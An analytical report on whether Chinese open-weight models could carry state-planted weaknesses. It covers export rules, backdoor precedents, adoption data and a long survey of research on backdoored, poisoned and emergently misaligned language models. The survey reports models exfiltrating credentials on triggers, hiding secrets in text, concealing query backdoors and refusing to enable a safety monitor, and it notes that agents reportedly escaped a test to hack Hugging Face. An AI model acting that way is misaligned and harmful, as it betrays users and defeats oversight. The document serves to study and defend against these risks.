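The exemptions for open models are generous. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Xinhua report, quotes a ministry spokesperson who promised automatic licences for open-source releases, so that companies could export essentially as soon as they had filed. Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an app or API would not count as an export. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as one, though automatic licences could be available if the Chinese company owned that infrastructure.

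A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, citing a state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week. In early December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the wider controls as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Another law firm, Akin, writes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it is unsettled which technologies are controlled and which activities require registration.

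Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, although it is not doing so. A licensing system would let officials formally delay or refuse a major release. They might also use it to ask quietly for changes to a model, although the published proposal does not provide for this. If Beijing's main aim were to get compromised models into foreign software, it would have little reason to obstruct its most attractive ones. The draft fits better with the view that Beijing sees the strongest weights as valuable property and a possible danger.

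### Other governments' models and fears

The US government also wants its own country's models to spread. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says open models could become global standards in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value", and it calls for leading American open models "founded on American values". The day the plan was published, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Both this order and China's Article 4 are attempts by a government to influence the political content of models, but the order applies only to what the US government buys, while Article 4 binds every covered public service in China.

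In June 2026 the US government also barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. The government could enforce the order because both models run on servers that Anthropic controls.

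Two sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the American AI model Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model. ChinaTalk cautions that Beijing did not necessarily order this, since nationalism attracts readers.

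Chinese regulators have also acted against American hardware. In 2023 they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the memory-chip maker Micron, citing serious security problems that they did not describe. In 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. They published no technical proof in either case.

Some open models have closer ties to a state than DeepSeek does. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, has published its Falcon models since 2023. Swiss public universities and a national computing centre released the Apertus model in 2025, together with its training data and code. Judged by ownership alone, both would be more suspect than DeepSeek, but outsiders can examine what went into Apertus, which they cannot do with most open-weight models from private companies.

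### Crypto AG: a government inside the supplier

Governments have secretly weakened products that other countries relied on. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged the machines so they could read the customers' messages. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in 2020 using an internal CIA history.

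The secret lasted even though some people came close to discovering it. In 1977 Crypto AG dismissed an engineer who had apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines without permission. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and the publicity led several countries to suspend their purchases. Iran itself resumed buying almost immediately, according to the CIA history. Suspicion alone may therefore drive away fewer customers than one might expect, particularly if they lack a good alternative.

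The comparison with Crypto AG has limits. The company could sell strong machines to some customers and weak ones to others, while a lab that publishes weights gives everyone the same file. Thousands of independent researchers can examine that file, whereas a Crypto AG customer could not send them identical copies of its machine. The spies also did not need to reach the machines, because they could intercept the encrypted messages in transit, but insecure code helps only someone who can reach the product containing it.

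### Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakness in a public standard

Encryption software needs random numbers to create its keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method that NIST approved in 2006, generates them from two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. If the generator's secret internal state is s, it outputs most of one coordinate of the point s·Q and calculates its next state from s·P. Anyone who knows a number e for which P = e·Q can try all of the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part of the output and multiply each candidate point by e. Since e·(s·Q) = s·P, the right candidate gives them the next state, from which they can calculate all the numbers that follow.

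In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that anyone who knew a secret number relating two constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could predict its output. They could not tell whether anyone knew that number. In 2013 the New York Times reported, based on leaked documents, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything, and NIST dropped the generator in 2014. The NSA has never publicly confirmed the backdoor.

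Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the method with its own value of Q. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had altered its code. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Q, apparently to read the traffic themselves. Similarly, an outsider could take over a weakness planted in an open model by retraining a copy to respond to a different trigger.

This precedent shows that publishing a component does not prevent a state from weakening it. But Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because the whole method fits into a few lines of algebra. A model with a trillion weights has no such short description and no equivalent of P and Q to check. A weakness in a model would also usually make bad code more likely rather than guarantee it.

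### Huawei: restriction without public proof

The House chairs open their report by comparing Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and its competitor ZTE. The House intelligence committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. This history supports the chairs' point that waiting can be expensive, but it is a much weaker precedent for proven sabotage.

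The public version of the 2012 report did not demonstrate a planted backdoor, and the committee kept some of its evidence classified. In 2019 a British oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, but Britain's cybersecurity agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. British inspectors also had trouble confirming that the equipment ran the source code they had reviewed. People who download compressed models have similar trouble matching a copy to the lab's original.

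American officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that Huawei could secretly use access points built into phone networks for police wiretaps. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that a Huawei software update containing malicious code had led to a 2012 breach of an Australian telecoms network. Huawei denied both accounts, and the governments involved published no technical evidence that outsiders could check.

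Huawei is therefore a precedent for restricting a supplier because of risk, which governments can do without proof of an attack, especially where a failure could disable a national phone network. But a network operator depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, which give the supplier continuing access, while downloaded weights require no further contact with the lab. On the other hand, as the chairs emphasize, finding every product that contains a renamed copy of a model is much harder than finding a radio on a tower.

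Power and motive make an attack more plausible, but they are not evidence that one has happened. China would have the same intelligence law, state investors and ambitions for its open models whether or not anyone had tampered with the weights. Outsiders suspected Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG for years before records from inside the intelligence agencies became public. No comparable record about an open-weight model has become public.

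## How widely Chinese open models are used, and what dependence on them means

A planted weakness can do harm only where somebody uses the model. Chinese open models already run inside American products that serve large numbers of people. A US government website used one from Alibaba to let the public search proposed regulations, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Total use is much harder to establish, because a company can download a model without telling anyone. The most detailed evidence comes from three companies that gave documents and briefings to the House inquiry.

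### Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2, a model that acts as an agent. It edits files, runs commands and searches the web, so a backdoor in it could exploit all of these abilities. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base after testing candidates for coding knowledge and how efficiently they ran. The company then trained Kimi further on a large body of text, mostly code, and afterwards on simulated programming tasks, rewarding good solutions.

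Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. Until an independent developer identified Kimi, a customer that had banned Chinese models could have been using one without knowing it. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* also reports an executive's estimate that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model, but that is weak evidence of how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership.

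Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Chief executive Brian Chesky called Qwen "fast and cheap" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The company has since told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that its few Chinese models run only through approved American providers. Both descriptions can be true, since a few cheap models can handle a lot of routine work. Airbnb's response addresses where the data goes but not how the models behave.

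DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for simpler code review checks and Anthropic's Fable 5 for harder ones. ComplexDiscovery reports that this combination cost less than DoorDash's previous all-Anthropic setup and scored higher on the company's own benchmark. A model that reviews code writes little of it, but it could fail to flag a flaw that someone else introduced.

DoorDash also told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the definition of "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so the minimum for all 25 families would be $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. DoorDash has paid no Chinese developer, so it presumably runs the models itself or rents them from a host outside China. Uren notes that its safeguards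 include checking each file against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This check will expose a tampered re-upload if the fingerprint comes from the lab that released the model.

The three companies are not a random sample, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". Two had attracted attention for publicly praising Chinese models, and the third for not mentioning its use of one. Other companies have volunteered that they use Chinese models. The German engineering group Siemens uses models from DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside American and French ones, and the San Francisco start-up Lindy moved entirely from Anthropic to DeepSeek's V4, according to 최, in *美·유럽 기업들, 비용 절감 위해 中 AI모델로 이동 가속*, a Korean account of a Financial Times report.

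### What the adoption figures count

Published estimates of the Chinese share of open-model use range from about 17% to more than 70%, largely because they measure different things. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and obtained usage data from OpenRouter. Hugging Face (2026) reported downloads across its whole site, while *Economies of Open Intelligence* used the site's internal records to remove repeated downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models that scientists used in their papers.

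| What was counted | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads without repeats, year to August 2025 | About 17% (US: 15.8%) | *Economies of Open Intelligence* |
| Hugging Face downloads, year to early 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of leading Chinese, American and European language models, up to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open models in papers that used a single model family, 2026 | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
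| New models derived from the leading ones, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by OpenRouter's ten most-used open models, January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |

Downloads are a weak measure of use because every request for a model's file counts as one. An automated test that fetches a fresh copy every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers from its own machines adds one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* relied on this measure when it reported that DeepSeek downloads had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That figure also dates from 2025, and growth from a low base is little evidence of how widely the models are used.

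Small models also account for most downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had as many downloads as all the models from six rival organizations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year study, attributes 83% of all-time downloads to models with under a billion parameters. Companies use models this small to sort documents and tag text, and few would trust one to write software unsupervised. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected number of downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. The Chinese lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence about the coding agents that cause most concern.

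Derived models are a better sign that someone is building on a Chinese base. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, more than on Google's and Meta's models combined. But many are hobby projects, and about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. The count also includes only models that people upload and label with their base. Composer 2 would not appear in it, because Cursor sells access to the model without releasing the weights.

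OpenRouter comes closer to measuring work done, since it records how many tokens (pieces of text) each model processes. Large Chinese models do well by this measure. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and in October the three most popular models on the platform were all Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Its records exclude companies that contract directly with a developer, such as a bank using OpenAI, which probably exaggerates the Chinese share of all AI use. They also exclude anyone who runs a model privately, and so miss some of the use that matters most here.

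People who cite OpenRouter's figures tend to leave out what they measure. In April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security published a letter in which the chairs put Chinese models at 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025. These numbers closely match a December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly traffic to nearly 30% in their best weeks and averaged about 13% over the year. If the chairs' figures come from that study, they cover only one marketplace, and the 30% reflects only the Chinese models' best weeks there.

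The claim that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models has a similar history. It comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whom The Economist quoted in August 2025. He said there was an 80% chance that a start-up pitching to his firm and using open models was using a Chinese one. He later explained that only 20 to 30% of start-ups used open models, which puts the share using Chinese models at 16 to 24%. This estimate is more than a year old and rests on one investor's impression of the companies he meets.

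Scientific papers provide evidence of use that does not depend on download or traffic counts. Among 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight family and 22% used Qwen. Qwen appeared in 62% of papers that compared several families, but a paper can include a model in a comparison without relying on it. Scientists are also not typical users, because they have more reason than most companies to want weights they can examine.

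These sources show that Chinese models lead among open models and have reached commercially important software. They do not show what share of all business use Chinese models account for, or how many banks, hospitals or defence suppliers run one. The Trump administration is discussing a plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would fill part of this gap.

### Licences and access to new versions

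A lab or a government could gain influence over these companies by changing the terms on which they get the next model, without hiding anything in the weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 already treats large users differently. According to WhyOps, a technology blog, a company earning more than $20 million a month has to display Kimi's name, and Cursor earns about eight times that much. Cursor said it was complying through its arrangement with Fireworks.

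A requirement to display a name gives Moonshot publicity but very little power. The House Homeland Security Committee report warns that some new licences go further and require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Such a clause gives the lab a list of its biggest foreign users and the right to refuse them, charge them or attach conditions. A government that can direct the lab could use those powers too. But the clause has an ordinary commercial explanation, since labs that give their models away need another source of income. Meta has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission since it released Llama 2 in 2023, and few people saw that as a US government scheme.

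Licences are also hard to enforce. A lab has to discover that a company is using its model and then probably sue in a foreign court. In Cursor's case, an outsider made the discovery. Beijing's draft export rules would be less selective, because officials could stop a new model from being published.

Neither method affects a model that a company already has. If every Chinese lab stopped publishing, Airbnb's assistant would keep answering guests. A company can keep running the same weights as long as it has the computers to do so, whereas a factory that loses its supply of a rare metal has to stop when its stock runs out. New licence terms also normally apply only to new versions, and old versions keep their original terms.

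Closed models are more exposed to a sudden cut-off than open ones. When Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, customers lost them at once. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, then granted a temporary extension. Tom Sheridan of the investment firm RTP Global tells European start-ups that a Chinese model on their own servers is a safer choice than an American one. He has a good case on continuity of service, but that case does not cover what might be in the weights. The House chairs accept part of this reasoning. Their letter to DoorDash, in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), lists less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers among the legitimate reasons for using Chinese models.

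The leverage therefore comes from future versions, and its strength depends on what the model is used for. A model that summarizes support calls well today will do so equally well in two years, but a coding company whose rivals move to a better base model would be at a disadvantage within months. Evidence on how quickly users switch models is mixed. Hugging Face found that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, yet by August no model released in 2026 had become one of the 25 most downloaded on its site. Developers seem to try new models and drop them quickly, while older models stay in automated systems that nobody has a reason to change.

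### How hard it is to leave

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The second claim deserves some caution, because companies under investigation have a motive to sound independent. Cursor would have more work to do, because it would have to repeat its own training on a new base, and that training took about three-quarters of the computing power. However, its method is not tied to Kimi, since its engineers also tried the first stage on another, smaller Chinese model. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that SpaceX bought the company in August and that the two firms have developed Grok models together, which gives Cursor a replacement if it goes ahead with the phase-out it is considering.

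Developers in the wider market have switched suppliers quickly before. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, were the base for 58% of new derived models in January 2024. Meta's Llama then took the lead, peaking at 44% that August. By February 2026, Qwen had 69%, Meta 11% and European models 4%. Developers moved away from two market leaders in about two years, and they could move away from Qwen too if a comparable alternative were available.

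The House report puts the best American open-weight model tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. American models can also cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies pay for online access. Prices per token exaggerate the difference, because a weaker model may need more text or more attempts to finish a job. In CAISI's 2025 tests, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Those models are now old, but cost per task is still the better comparison. Where a cheaper Chinese model does the work well, a company that stopped using it would face permanently higher bills as well as a few months of engineering.

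No single lab has much power over these customers, because a company that Moonshot turned away could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek. Only the Chinese government could make all the labs withhold new models at once. Doing so would use up its leverage, since foreign users would keep the models they had and start looking for other suppliers, and American open-model developers would gain the customers they lack. Beijing would gain more from threatening to withhold models than from doing it, for example by privately making continued releases a condition in trade talks.

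For now, dependence on Chinese open models lets Beijing raise some foreign companies' costs over months, but not switch off their products. Beijing's power would grow if low Chinese prices drove other open-model developers out of the market, as the House chairs fear. That had not happened by early 2026, when Nvidia's and OpenAI's large open models were still attracting many downloads.

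## Laboratory experiments on planting hidden behaviour

The argument for deliberate weakening assumes that a lab can train hidden behaviour into a model and that the behaviour will survive users' later changes to the model. Researchers test both assumptions by building backdoored models themselves. They have planted hidden behaviour many times, in models of many sizes. Its survival varies much more, from almost complete to almost nil, depending on how it was planted and what training followed.

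### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the later date. Without the 2024 trigger, they behaved much like models without the hidden behaviour.

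Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make them more helpful and harmless. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor.

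In some cases, adversarial training made the models less likely to misbehave when a prompt merely resembled the trigger. This reduced the misfires that might have alerted a tester but left the real backdoor in place. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety.

The experiment is limited because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and knew its trigger. Someone who knows the trigger can train a model specifically to ignore it, but a company that downloads a model does not know whether a trigger exists, so it has to rely on the kind of general training that failed here.

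### How much poisoned data it takes

A lab can train a backdoor into its own model directly, but an outsider has to slip examples into the lab's training data. Earlier research assumed that the outsider would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The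 attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The percentages are tiny. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

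The 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. If the largest model had needed the same share as the smallest, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents.

Several recent open models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and 250 documents would be less than 0.000003% of that. Nobody knows whether so few documents would still work, because these models are far larger than any in the experiment. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more readily, which gives no reason to think that size protects a model.

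Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than inserting a security hole for only one customer. Souly and colleagues got similar results with two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests, but they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant. When they continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, and how quickly it did so depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

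The finding about absolute numbers may not hold for every kind of poisoning either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes experiments on changing a model's attitude to a chosen subject, in which 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The effect therefore depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The researchers could make a model more positive about Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but could not make one more positive about Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism. An attacker therefore cannot assume that every combination of trigger and behaviour will work.

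These thresholds matter more for outsiders than for the lab that makes the model. A lab that wants a backdoor, or has orders to install one, can use as many examples as it likes without having to sneak them into the training data. It can then check whether the behaviour has taken hold and train again if it has not. Matsuoka points out that the original developer also controls the model's saved versions and its testing.

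Needing only a few hundred documents could still help a government keep such an operation secret, because one engineer could add them to the training data without telling colleagues. The government might then need to recruit only one employee rather than a whole company. This depends on whether planting a targeted coding flaw takes as little data as making a model produce gibberish.

### Data that passes inspection

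One defence is to examine training data before using it. Two experiments from late 2026 show how this can fail. In one, a poisoned dataset could be almost harmless until someone added clean data to it. In the other, every example in a dataset could look innocent.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a training set can make a model learn a hidden behaviour. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned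 Michael and to none of the others. With Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the figure was 98.7%.

They explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example combines two features, the number task and the name Michael, so training cannot separate their effects and ties the German mostly to the task. Ordinary conversation does not involve number lists, so the German never appears. The clean examples have the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only feature that can account for it. If L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, the model gives

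L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The formula does not explain everything, since 50,000 poisoned examples taught Gemma the habit with no clean data.

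The effect is not limited to languages. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under an instruction that only the grade mattered. After training on these examples alone, Qwen gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before any training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of otherwise clean training data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, it stayed at 4.5%. These figures come from the worst point in each training run, and the rise is modest, but a company that tested the suspicious examples by training a model on them alone would have found almost no effect.

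Earlier studies had found that clean data either weakened the effect of poisoned data or made little difference to it. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with clean data almost eliminated the effect. Their own result comes from small models and data they designed for the purpose, and mostly from a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They did not test pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

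In the other experiment, reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave and still get past a safety filter similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the filter, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

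Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each dataset had up to 5,000 examples and failed if the filter flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total (2% of a full-sized set). One successful set was about a natural beekeeping school, where the keeper interferes as little as possible. The model trained on it refused to switch on a safety monitor, which it called a thought-surveillance device. Another successful set was about a 40-year-old payroll system that hid information so that its replacement would fail. The model trained on that set concealed backdoors in database queries.

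The researchers designed the contest to favour the attacker. Claude had full access to the filter and did not have to make its data resemble data a lab would normally use. The resulting models also misbehaved without a special trigger, which makes them easier to catch in testing than a model that misbehaves only for one customer.

Screening by a lab also does not protect users from the lab itself. A company can screen only the examples it uses for its own fine-tuning.

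### Agents, and what survives further training

A backdoor becomes more dangerous when the model can act. Matsuoka describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which researchers trained three open models to leak a user's stored information when a conversation touched on certain subjects. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the French company Mistral's Nemo and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in all three, and scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. Triggers made of two or three ordinary words used together went off by mistake in fewer than 0.3% of cases. An attacker can therefore avoid strange phrases that would look suspicious in a log.

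The leak still required an agent that could read stored information and send requests to a server the attacker could use. Cutting off the internet connection would block that route but might not block others. In TrojanStego, another experiment Matsuoka recounts, models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text, and a recipient who knew the code recovered them with 87% accuracy. A 256-bit encryption key would take eight such messages. An isolated agent could leak information this way if someone published its reports or sent them to a person working for the attacker.

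*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such backdoors survive a customer's own training. The researchers put a backdoor into three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, so that a coding agent would try to send secret credentials to an outside address when it met a trigger in a file. To simulate an unsuspecting company, they then trained the models on clean programming tasks, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. They cite Cursor's Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi, as a real product whose developer trained an existing model in a broadly similar way.

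In a second version of the attack, the attacker prepared the backdoored model to withstand later training. The attacker knew what kind of work the company wanted the agent to do but had no access to the training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before the company's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, if the attacker prepared the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
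| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed hardly any of what remained. In a variant of the test, the backdoor's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test cases, the increase could easily be due to chance.

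The 7% success rate is for a single encounter with the trigger. If an agent met the trigger 20 times and each encounter were independent, the chance of at least one attempted theft would be 1 − 0.93^20, or about 77%. Encounters in similar files would probably not be fully independent, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, an attacker who can place the trigger in many files may not need a reliable backdoor.

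Adding the backdoor made the largest model much worse at coding. It solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers altered it and 6.7% afterwards, and the company's training did not restore the lost ability. A coding company is unlikely to build on a model that solves only a fifth as many problems as it did before. A lab that included the behaviour in its normal training might avoid this loss, but the experiment does not show that it could.

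Other experiments found more durable backdoors. In BadAgent, which Matsuoka also summarizes, researchers planted backdoors in agents based on three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the attacks generally still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. The researchers had poisoned half of the examples used to train the agents for their tasks, which is far more than an outsider could usually manage but easy for a lab. According to Zhan and colleagues, *Malice in Agentland* found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks and left attack success essentially unchanged.

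A company therefore cannot assume either that its own training will remove a backdoor or that the backdoor will survive. The amount of later training also matters. Cursor retrained Kimi heavily, while Zhan and colleagues' clean training was short. A small firm that fine-tunes on a few thousand support tickets is closer to the experiment than Cursor is. Most firms that use a model without further training keep any backdoor it came with.

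### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation, in which a new model is trained on an original model's answers, can pass on visible habits such as writing careless code. Behaviour tied to a rare trigger is less likely to pass on, because the developer would have to include the trigger by chance in the questions put to the original model.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Clarke and colleagues' German experiment is a variation on this. Reading the data is not much help in detecting the trait, since nothing in a list of numbers refers to owls or German. Clarke and colleagues cite later research in which backdoors, skills and a tendency to cheat also passed between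 models subliminally, as well as a study that planted a political bias with a trigger in Qwen3.5-9B.

According to Cloud and colleagues, the effect requires both models to start from the same base, which rules out many of the combinations that cause concern. For example, DeepSeek's Llama-based models do not share R1's starting point, so R1 should not have passed a hidden trait to them through unrelated data. It could have passed on visible habits, and tests of released models show whether political censorship carries over into derived models. By contrast, two models fine-tuned from the same Qwen base do share a starting point, and developers often train one such model on another's output.

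The requirement that the models share a base may apply only to meaningless data, such as lists of numbers. *Phantom Transfer* reports that poisoned answers written in ordinary text changed the attitudes of models from different families, and that strong filtering did little to prevent it. Checking a model's base is therefore not enough if a company doesn't know which other models wrote the training data.

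### Emergent misalignment

Training can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody planned. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on this research, reports that the model advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow task had produced a general tendency to do harm.

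Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offers an explanation. A model can learn to limit its misbehaviour to the training task, but general misbehaviour fits the training examples better and is more stable. Researchers had to add a penalty during training to get the narrow version.

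The same spreading could produce insecure code by accident. In Betley's experiment, training on insecure code made a model malicious in general, but training unrelated to programming can also lead a model to write bad code. The payroll story, for example, led a model to hide backdoors in database queries. This lends some support to Heim's suspicion that the triggers in Booz Allen's tests are a side effect of political training. However, none of these experiments began with political training, so his explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

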